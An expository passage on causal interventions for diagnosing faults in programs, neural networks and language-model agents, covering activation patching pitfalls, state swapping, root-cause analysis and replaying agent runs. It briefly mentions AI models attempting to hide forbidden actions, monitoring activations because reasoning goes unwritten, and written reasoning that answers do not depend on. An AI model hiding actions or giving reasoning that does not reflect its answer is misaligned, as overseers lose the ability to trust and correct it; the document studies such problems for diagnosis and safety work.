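Even a simple linear translation can support more than one explanation. Suppose a network keeps its three inputs in separate units h1, h2 and h3, and outputs their sum. One researcher proposes that it adds the first two numbers and then the third, and identifies the partial sum with h1 and h2 together. Another proposes that it adds the last two and then the first, and identifies the partial sum with h2 and h3. With the earlier inputs, [1, 3, 5] and [4, 5, 6], the first researcher predicts an output of 14 after swapping h1 and h2, and the second predicts 12 after swapping h2 and h3. Both predictions are correct, and both explanations score 100% on every pair of inputs, even though the network adds all three numbers at once and never computes either partial sum.

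According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Maxime Méloux and others, 2025) shows that many algorithms can match the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), compares this problem with a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for chance results. Méloux and colleagues point out that methods for explaining neural networks, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

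In the three-number network, the two explanations are compatible if they only describe what happens after certain overrides. They conflict if the researchers also claim to know the order of the steps. Overriding h1 alone does not rule out either explanation, because each can be used to predict the new total. One reason to prefer a model with three separate values is that it predicts everything that both explanations predict and also covers overrides of each unit.

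More detailed tests can sometimes distinguish between explanations, as they did for the two logical formulas in GPT-2. An investigator looking for a fault doesn't need a unique explanation if every explanation that passes the tests puts the error in the same step, because the repair would be the same. Otherwise, the investigator needs another intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

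Access to the activations removes the uncertainty that Moore found in sealed machines, because anyone can then list exactly what each unit computes. But the uncertainty returns when researchers replace that list with a description short enough to understand.

### Choosing the variables

Interventions can mislead even when the investigator knows every part of a machine and can override each one perfectly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of a simple processor from the 1970s. They disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether the processor could still start each of three video games.

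Disabling some transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording explain that transistors carry out simple operations that have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be badly wrong to conclude that these transistors were responsible for *Donkey Kong*. We might draw that conclusion if we didn't know how processors work.

An adding circuit shows how the mistake can arise. In binary, 1 + 1 is 01 + 01, which requires carrying a digit, while 1 + 2 is 01 + 10, which does not. If one program only adds 1 and 1 and another only adds 1 and 2, disabling the part that carries digits breaks the first program but not the second. The part belongs to the adder, which both programs use, but the experiment makes it look specific to the first program. The experimental result is correct, and the mistake comes from measuring only whether each program runs, with no variable for the carried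 digit or the sum.

Researchers disagree about whether the individual units of a neural network are suitable variables. Many have avoided them because a single unit can respond to unrelated things, as when one unit in a well-known image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A common alternative is to train a second network to break the activations down into more understandable features, and study those.

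In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence against using units. Almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change to its size or training data. In a companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that individual units usually do little at a time, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that their activity is predictable.

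Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. The 28 adding units in Llama fit it well, because each group has a clear mathematical role. If the hypothesis holds more widely, investigators will have natural variables to start with. But transistors are also easy to describe individually, and that did not prevent misleading results in the processor. Investigators still have to find the larger variables, such as a total or a carried digit, that connect the units to the behaviour.

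Two leading laboratories have become less ambitious about doing this for a whole network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now gives more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

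One new priority is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Another is monitoring activations directly, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In Cheney's terms, a complete account of a network would have to agree with it globally, but an investigation of one incident needs only local agreement, so it may succeed even without a complete account.

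## Values the computation could never have produced

An override can put a computation into a state that no ordinary run reaches. Suppose a program stores a list of three temperatures along with the list's length, and uses both to calculate the average. A run fails, and an investigator who suspects the length overrides it with 5. The program now reads two extra numbers from whatever memory follows the list, and it may crash or return a meaningless average. Either result reveals little about why the original run failed, because in ordinary runs the length always matches the number of items.

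An unreachable value is an overridden value, or a combination of values, that no ordinary run of the computation produces. For example, a list of three items and a length of 5 are each normal, but they never occur together. The objection to such overrides is that whatever happens next may result from the override alone.

### When an unreachable value does no harm

Some unreachable values are harmless. In Cheney's division example, an ordinary run can't produce a denominator d of 1 when a and y are both 0, because d = a · y. But if an intervention sets d to 1 anyway, the contradiction has no effect, because the only later step is the division, which uses only d and n.

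Let E be the step that computes v from the input x, and let L be the later steps, which compute the output from v and some other values w. The original run returns L(E(x), w). A run that overrides v with v* returns L(v*, w).

This is a fair test of L if L is supposed to work when v* and w occur together. Division should work for any denominator except zero, so if f were still undefined at d = 1, there would be a fault in a step after d. The averaging step only has to work when the length matches the list, so a crash at length 5 is not a fault in that step.

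The override gives no evidence about how E behaves, because E does not appear in L(v*, w). The result would be the same whatever E had computed. Setting d to 1 therefore does not show which of the steps up to d was at fault, or whether those steps work for other inputs.

Correcting a fault can require a value that the faulty program could never produce. Zeller's sorting program always made *size* one too large, so *size* was never 2 for a list of two numbers until Zeller overrode it, though it would routinely be 2 in a correct program. For ordinary programs, what matters is whether the later steps should be able to handle the new state, even if the faulty program never reaches it. But nobody designed the steps of a neural network, so its ordinary runs are the main guide to what its later layers can handle.

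### When values from two runs become entangled

Delta debugging copies values from a real run, but a mixture of two real runs can still be unreachable. Copying a pointer's address between runs of the compiler crashed it immediately. Sumner and Zhang showed in 2013 that other mixtures can mislead an investigator without a crash. One of their examples ends with these lines:

```
if y > 1 and z < 6:
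    y := 5
else:
    y := y + 1
print y
```

| Run | y | z | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing run | 1 | 3 | false | 2 |
| Failing run | 2 | 6 | false | 3 |
| Passing run with y := 2 | 2 | 3 | true | 5 |
| Passing run with y := 2 and z := 6 | 2 | 6 | false | 3 |

Copying y alone gives 5, which neither run printed. Delta debugging therefore reports that y and z together caused the output of 3. But z did not contribute to the difference, since the condition was false in both original runs. Combining the new y with the old z made the condition true, so the program took a path that neither run had taken.

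Sumner and Zhang prevent this by recording every branch decision in both runs. The altered run then follows three rules:

- If both runs went the same way at a branch, the altered run goes that way too.
- If they went different ways, the program tests the condition as usual.
- If only one run reached the branch, the altered run does what that run did.

In the example, the condition stays false, so copying y alone gives 3. Halpern's 2015 definition works similarly, since it lets an investigator hold other variables at their actual values. The drawback is that forcing the branch is itself an override. Without it, the program would print 5 for y = 2 and z = 3. The method explains why two runs differ, but it does not predict what the program would do with the mixed values.

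Values from the two runs can also interfere with each other without any branch. Suppose a list holds 0, 1, 2 and 3 in positions 0 to 3, and a program stores 5 at position z and then prints the number at position y. With y = 1 and z = 2 it prints 1, and with y = 2 and z = 3 it prints 2. Copying y = 2 into the first run makes it print 5, because the program reads the position it has just overwritten. A stricter version of the method would detect this by checking where each value came from, but Sumner and Zhang judged it too slow to use. In their tests, such interference caused errors only when it changed a branch, which the simpler version prevents.

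Their other objection to the earlier method was that it altered only the passing run. Suppose the last lines of a program are:

```
if x > y:
    x := 3
print x
```

Just before these lines, the passing run has x = 5 and y = 3, so it prints 3. The failing run has x = 1 and y = 6, so it prints 1. Copying x = 1 into the passing run is enough to make it print 1. But copying x = 5 into the failing run makes it print 5, because 5 is not greater than 6. To make it print 3, we have to copy y as well. The failing run went wrong partly because it skipped a line, and altering only the passing run can miss why it did. Sumner and Zhang therefore require a set of values to reproduce each run's result in the other run.

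They also save time by tracing back from the wrong output through the steps that differ between the runs, and testing only the values they find there. They compared their method with the earlier kind of state swapping on 15 real bugs in five programs:

| | Earlier state swapping | Sumner and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Root causes found | 4 | 11 |
| Average number of reruns | 1,109 | 125 |
| Average time | 13.8 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

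Entanglement had spoiled the earlier method's explanations for 11 of the bugs, and skipped steps had spoiled them for five. Sumner and Zhang checked each explanation by hand and found nothing missing or unnecessary in their own method's explanations, although they were judging by the criteria they had designed it to meet. Their method missed the root cause in four cases. It correctly explained why the two runs differed, but the passing run was too unlike the failing one to reveal the bug.

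### In-distribution interventions

Investigators can't rerun an outage in a large cloud service with one measurement changed, but they can fit a structural causal model to the service's records and override values in the model. This creates another kind of unreachable value, because the records come mostly from normal operation and the model may be badly wrong about other conditions.

In *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions*, Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) look for the component that caused an abnormal result, such as a long delay. To count as a root cause, a component must have an abnormal measurement while the components that feed into it have normal ones, and returning its measurement to a normal value must make the final result normal.

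Several existing methods test the second condition with a counterfactual, an estimate of how this particular incident would have gone if the suspect value had been different. They first estimate the random influences, or noise, present during the incident, and then keep that noise fixed while they override the suspect value. They estimate the noise by subtracting the model's prediction from what actually happened, which requires running the model on the abnormal value.

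For example, suppose a delay equals the square of the load plus a little noise, and the load is normally close to 1. The formula 2 × load − 1 then closely approximates all the recorded data. During an incident, the load rises to 10 and the noise is 0.1, so the delay is 100.1. With a normal load of 1, it would have been 1.1.

| Step | Counterfactual estimate | In-distribution estimate |
|---|---|---|
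| Predicted delay at a load of 10 | 19 | not needed |
| Noise | 100.1 − 19 = 81.1 | a typical small value, such as −0.1 |
| Predicted delay at a load of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated delay after the fix | 82.1 | 0.9 |

The counterfactual method indicates that reducing the load would not have helped, so it wrongly rules out the load as the cause. The in-distribution method draws its noise from normal operation, so it never has to evaluate the model at a load of 10.

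Nagalapatti and colleagues prove upper limits on the errors of counterfactuals and in-distribution interventions for a simple chain of components with added noise. Only the limit for counterfactuals grows with the difference between abnormal and normal values. The limit for in-distribution interventions includes the typical size of the noise, because the borrowed noise differs from the noise that was actually present. These upper limits don't determine which method is more accurate in a given case. In one simulation with very large noise, counterfactuals were slightly more accurate.

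The table shows the share of root causes that each method ranked at the top. PetShop is a public set of test cases from a cloud service. The simulated systems each had several root causes. The method in the middle column takes its list of candidates from the in-distribution method but tests them with counterfactuals.

| Test | Existing counterfactual method | In-distribution method with counterfactuals | In-distribution method |
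|---|---|---|---|
| PetShop, low latency | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| PetShop, high latency | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| PetShop, temporal latency | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulated, linear | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulated, nonlinear with added noise | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Simulated, nonlinear with mixed-in noise | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The last two columns differ only in how they estimate the effect of a fix, so they give the fairest comparison. Counterfactuals work well when the system is linear, because a fitted line remains accurate outside the recorded range. They do worst when noise enters the system in a way the model cannot separate out.

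A simple method that checks only the first condition scored 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00 on PetShop, so testing possible fixes added little there. The same method scored 0.40, 0.03 and 0.00 on the simulated systems, which included abnormal components that had almost no effect on the final result. The in-distribution method also assumes that no path to the final result contains more than one root cause.

### What to put in place of an activation

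To test whether part of a neural network matters, researchers have to replace its activation with another value. Suppose a unit h is always 9 or 11, and the next step subtracts 10. In the run we are studying, h is 11 and the result is 1.

| Replacement | New h | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | whether the network can do without everything the unit contributes |
| Average | 10 | 0 | whether the differences between inputs matter |
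| Value from another input | 9 | −1 | whether the output changes when the unit carries another input's information |
| Added noise, here 6 | 17 | 7 | whether the output survives a disturbance |

Of the replacement values in this example, only the one from another input is a value the unit normally takes. The unit can't produce even the average. Setting the unit to zero removes the constant 10 as well as the part that varies, which is why *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a large effect from zeroing a component only as evidence that the model needs that component in some way.

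Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's value. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing is the harm done when the replacement misleads later layers. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. For the median component in GPT-2, when completing sentences about Mary and John, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the component's average value, and 18% as much as its value on a random input. Most of the damage that researchers measure with those replacements therefore comes from spoofing. The best constant may still be a value that the network never produces.

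The choice of replacement values can change a study's conclusion. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that seemed necessary for a prediction and replaced the values of all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were values from other inputs. Zeros looked better partly because they also removed components that had been working against the prediction. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed slightly specialised for the group of inputs they came from, but only when the replacement values were taken from other inputs. The effect disappeared with zeros and was not statistically significant with averages.

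Meng and colleagues' use of noise raises doubts about their finding that MLPs in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL are especially important for recalling facts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise to the subject with substituting a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with substituted subjects, where it hardly stood out. On the task about Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely stopped an early attention head in the smaller GPT-2 from detecting the repeated name as it usually does. They recommend substituting words over adding noise, but they do not claim that results from noise are false, and on some arithmetic tasks substitution gave the sharper peak.

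### Switching on an idle pathway

A patch can also succeed by using part of a network that is normally idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that simply returns its input. It has three hidden units and computes:

```
h1 = x
h2 = 0
h3 = x
y  = 2·h2 + h3
```

The output depends on x only through h3. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and copy values from a run with x = 5.

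| What we copy | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The sum h1 + h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The sum h1 + h2 is 1 in one run and 5 in the other. Copying the 5 into the first run means adding 4, which the patch divides equally between the two units. This raises h2 from 0 to 2, and the output becomes 5, as it would if we had copied h3. A researcher might conclude that the network carries x in h1 + h2, although h1 never affects the output and h2 is 0 in every ordinary run.

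Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They used DAS on sentences about Mary and John to find a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% leaves no preference on average, and a larger one means the average preference has switched to the wrong name. The last column shows the effect after they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output.

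| What they patched | Reduction | Reduction without the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | – |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| One direction in the hidden state after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it hurt the model a lot. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that should make no difference. The direction in the hidden state kept nearly all its effect without such a part, so Makelov and colleagues consider it genuine.

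They also link this problem to editing facts. ROME's change to an MLP's weights is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so an edit can succeed by activating an idle pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This may help explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits worked in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that h3, the unit that really carries x in the small network, fails the same test. Part of a change in h3 is equivalent to a change in h2 and h3 together that cancels out in the output. Without that part, copying h3 from the run with x = 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so it loses 80% of its effect.

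Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's chosen name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters because several components may contribute to one answer. The experiment on facts trained and tested DAS on the same single pair of facts, so the direction it found might not work for others.

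Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test on its own, but their claim that swaps stay among the activations that inputs can produce is not always true. In the small network, every input gives activations of the form (x, 0, x), but copying h1 + h2 gives (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. The patch shows something about what the network can do, but not how it computed its answer in an ordinary run, which is what someone tracing an error needs to know.

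### Activations outside their normal range

Interventions often produce activations that don't occur in ordinary runs. Suppose the ordinary activations of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary, but copying the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exhaustive swapping eventually produces points outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the units' axes. They also found that three popular methods, including DAS, produce activations outside the usual distribution in real models.

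A value the computation could never have produced does no harm if later steps ignore how it differs from ordinary values, as with d in the division example. But it can activate a hidden pathway. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built, adding the average difference between two classes changed the classification of both test inputs. One change went through a unit that ordinary members of the new class also use, while the other went through a unit that no ordinary input activates. They could reduce such departures from ordinary values with an extra training penalty, but they had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

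Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied that problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways stayed off for every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could tell which successful patches depended on the pathways by switching them off during a patch.

Distance from normal activations did not identify successes that used a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at this, where guessing scores 0.5. Those successes were often closer to normal activations than genuine ones.

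A better test limits each unit in the layers after the patch to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The list with the wrong length has the same problem, since neither 3 items nor a length of 5 is unusual alone. A version of the test that also covers combinations did better in most cases, but on one model and task it was no better than guessing.

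DAS was especially likely to use the added pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, when these pathways could push units outside their range, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%.

Hidden pathways seem to be much rarer in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful patches by standard methods relied on units outside their normal range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions it would normally use, 49 of its 154 successes on a grammar task showed signs of a hidden pathway. These figures do not rule out unusual combinations of normal values, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the added pathways that kept every unit within its normal range.

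### Checks for an experimenter

Several checks can reveal whether an override's effect comes from an unreachable value:

- **Compare the program's path with the original runs.** If an altered run takes a branch that neither original run took, its values may be entangled, as in Sumner and Zhang's examples.
- **Swap in both directions.** A value that produces the failure in a passing run may not be enough to repair the failing run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the same warning for neural networks.
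- **Try several replacements.** *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked attention heads using zeros, averages, values from other inputs and random values with a matching average and spread, and the ranking remained stable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its main experiments with averages because a model has no reason to treat zero as neutral.
- **Use a closely matched input.** Zhang and Nanda's replaced subjects keep the rest of the sentence intact, so the activations are more likely to fit together.
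- **Keep a fitted model within its data.** Nagalapatti and colleagues' results show how a sensible override can still give a wrong answer if the calculation uses the model's prediction for an abnormal value.
- **Patch the whole component as well as the part.** If one direction has a large effect and the whole layer has none, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the patch may have switched on an idle pathway.
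- **Limit later units to their normal ranges.** If the effect disappears, it probably depended on abnormal activity. If it remains, Liu and Chen's results show that an unusual combination could still be responsible.
- **Repeat the patch in other contexts.** Grant and colleagues give an example in which the same patch produces the expected class in one context and a different class in another.

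## Correcting single steps in machine-learning pipelines and language-model agents

Many systems built from neural networks produce intermediate values that anyone can read, whereas nobody can look at an activation and say what it should have been. An image-captioning system, for example, passes lists of words and draft sentences from one component to the next, and a language-model agent works through a series of messages, searches and commands. A person can notice that one of these is wrong, replace it and let the rest of the system run.

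### Correcting the parts of a captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captions photographs using three components:

- The detector looks at the photograph and lists words for what it shows, each with a score.
- The language model, which does not see the photograph, turns the words into 500 likely captions.
- The reranker picks the caption that best matches the photograph.

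Online workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 photographs. They added words to the detector's list or removed them, deleted captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. After each correction, the later components ran as usual, and workers rated the final caption.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
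| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected correcting the detector to help more than correcting the reranker. The result helps in deciding what to improve, but it does not show that the reranker made the most mistakes. The reranker comes last, so correcting it can make up for earlier errors, just as overriding the final value did in the payment program.

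Some corrections made captions worse. The detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed that word, the caption described a person instead, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the verbs in the detector's lists slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. The language model could not always build a sensible sentence from the right verbs, and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office".

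A caption like that needs both the right words and a language model that can use them, so neither correction is enough alone. The three corrections made separately raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, while making all three together raised it by 29.1. Some corrections spoiled captions, so the exact number of photographs that needed more than one correction can't be calculated from these totals. If none had, the number would be at least 16, or 1.6% of the photographs. It could be higher, because the sum counts a caption twice if either of two corrections would repair it.

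The complete set of corrections cost $1,850. The last row of the table is a limit rather than a forecast, because the corrections assumed perfect components, which no engineer can build.

### The decisive error in an agent's run

An agent chooses an action, such as searching the web or issuing a refund, reads the result and then chooses the next action. Some systems combine several agents, one of which plans the work and instructs the others. A run can have more than a hundred steps.

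Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Then the decisive error is at step

t* = the smallest t for which Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

The definition keeps the steps before t unchanged and assumes that the actions after t adjust to be correct. In a real replay, however, the agent chooses its own later actions and may make a second mistake. A step can therefore meet the definition even if correcting it and replaying the run would still end in failure.

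Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the decisive errors. They judged what a correction would have done without running it. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels.

The language model GPT-4o then tried to find the labelled steps. Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the responsible agent, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Reading the log one step at a time was the best method for identifying the step, but it was right 14.2% of the time, barely better than the 11.6% expected from choosing a step at random, averaged the same way.

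Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of the dataset from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps in the prompt and adding the experts' guidelines. They also reviewed 29 of the labels and found 14 uncertain. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, and in seven cases there was no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 cases with reliable labels, but in only 7% of the uncertain ones.

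Simple shortcuts can produce high scores on other datasets. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple classifier that looks at each step on its own. It found all 311 labelled errors in the ALFAgent dataset, but only 21.2% when it could not see the agent's written reasoning, so something in the wording of that reasoning revealed the errors. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the error was right 67–96% of the time on the data they examined.

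Naagarajan and Streif also checked 596 failures by replaying them. Only 66 had a step after which the task could no longer succeed. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while it could still have finished. For the 66 confirmed cases, always naming the last step was little better than chance.

### Editing a step and replaying the run

DoVer treats a diagnosis of a failed run as a hypothesis to test. It divides the run into separate attempts at the task, and a language model suggests what went wrong in each. DoVer then restores the system to the suspect step, edits the planning agent's message or plan, and runs the task from there three times.

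With the edit, 17.6% of attempts succeeded on two sets of difficult web tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on maths problems. Ma and colleagues also classified the diagnoses for the web tasks. They counted a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three replays succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edited instruction in at least two replays but made little progress. If the agents did not carry it out, the result was usually inconclusive.

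| Tasks | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, and it did, but the run still failed. The agent had already opened that file in the original run. In an inconclusive case, DoVer instructed the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Ma and colleagues added a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files. DoVer could then repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

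Several methods from 2026 follow the same approach:

| Method | Failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| CausalFlow | 1,299 | 42.7% |
| One targeted edit, in *Repair or Resample?* | 536 | 20.15% |
| VERSE, one edit | 298 | 50.3% |
| VERSE, up to five edits | 298 | 67.1% |

The tasks and agents differ too much for these rates to rank the methods, and the methods also count repairs differently. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tried three replacements for each step and held the step responsible if any of them led to success. It reran the later steps only for programming tasks, and used a model to predict what would have happened in the others. On the programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of the failures. Asking the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3%, but this can fix a program without revealing which step was wrong.

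The results in *VERSE* (2026) suggest that some agent failures, like some bad captions, need more than one correction. Allowing up to five edits repaired about 50 more runs, although the extra edits also gave the agent more chances to succeed.

### Successes that would have happened anyway

Agents choose their actions partly at random, so a replay can succeed without any correction. To find out whether a correction helped, an investigator has to replay the run from the same step many times with it and many times without it.

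Suppose 2 of 10 replays succeed with the agent's original action and 7 of 10 succeed with the corrected one. The correction raises the estimated success rate from 20% to 70%, an effect of 50 percentage points. If the correction never turns a success into a failure, about two of the seven successes would have happened without it, but we can't tell which two. A single successful replay with the correction therefore doesn't show that the correction caused the success.

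Even the 50 points could be partly luck. If the correction made no difference, the nine successes in 20 replays would be split at random between the two groups of ten, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from roughly 7 to 74 points. With 20 replays in each group and the same success rates, the split would be 14 to 4, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

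Three replays are therefore a small sample. If an agent recovers unaided in one replay out of five, a useless edit will pass DoVer's test of two successes in three about 10% of the time. CausalFlow's rule is more lenient, requiring only one of three replacements to succeed. At the same recovery rate, it would misidentify a harmless step as responsible 49% of the time, though less often where the later steps are deterministic.

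Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often failed runs recover by luck. Restarting the whole task, with or without advice from another model, repaired at most 6.9% of their failures in three attempts, while one targeted edit repaired 20.15%. Luck therefore seems to explain only part of the edit's success. But a run resumed partway through may have a different chance of recovering by luck than one restarted from the beginning.

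*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compares a replacement action with the agent's original action at the same step of a failed run. The agents handle refunds, orders and stock for a simulated shop, where the software can restore any earlier state exactly. A language model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action. The agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from the original action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates.

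Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. With the best model's corrections, 55.8% of the replays succeeded, 51.3 percentage points more than with the original actions. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. Replays from randomly chosen steps succeeded 27.7% of the time with no correction, even though Canale and Soulis had chosen failures that rarely recovered when replayed from an early step.

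One of the failures shows why the starting point matters. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but its email to them was missing something.

| Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up one more order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

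Changing the refund turned a run that often recovered into one that never did. The other two replacements, nine steps apart, both helped, so a successful repair does not identify a single faulty step. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the shop's policy at step 5 and therefore issues the wrong refund at step 40. An investigator can repair the run at either step, but only step 5 went wrong when everything before it was right.

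Randomness can also make an early step appear to cause a failure when it didn't. Suppose a run has three steps, only the second matters, and the agent gets that step wrong half the time. If we rerun a failed run from step 1, the agent also chooses again at step 2, so half the reruns succeed. Rerunning from step 2 gives the same result, while rerunning from step 3 never helps. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore attributes the failure to the last step from which rerunning still makes a difference, here step 2. It treats the run as a structural causal model and uses Shapley values when two steps jointly cause a failure. The method gave the right answers in two artificial cases, but Shah did not test its accuracy on real failures.

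These comparisons also require the replay to start from the state the original run had reached. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved and restored a system's state at 24 points. One of the system's tools failed at random, and the saved state omitted the program's position in its random-number sequence. The restored run diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when it failed 20% of the time. Restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Saving the random-number position as well removed every divergence.

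None of these divergences changed the final result. Comparing two replays from the same saved state would still be fair, though the comparison might not describe the run that failed.

Editing an agent's history can cause another mismatch, between the log and the agent's environment. If an agent has deleted a file and an investigator edits the log to remove the deletion, the file is still missing. The agent then continues from a state that no ordinary run produces.

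### Whether the answer uses the written steps

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps may not be intermediate values that the answer depends on. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are, using tasks where the written steps fully determine the answer. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist, where each item is worth a fixed number of points, and then gives the total. The researchers changed some of the items, left the student's answer alone, and asked the model for the total again. If the model uses its checklist, its new total should match the changed items.

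They tested 12 models on four tasks. The table gives averages over the models.

| Task | What the model writes | Answer fits the original steps | Answer fits the edited steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims | answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements about tables | database query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
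| Predicting a program's output | value of each variable | 46% | 30% | 23% |

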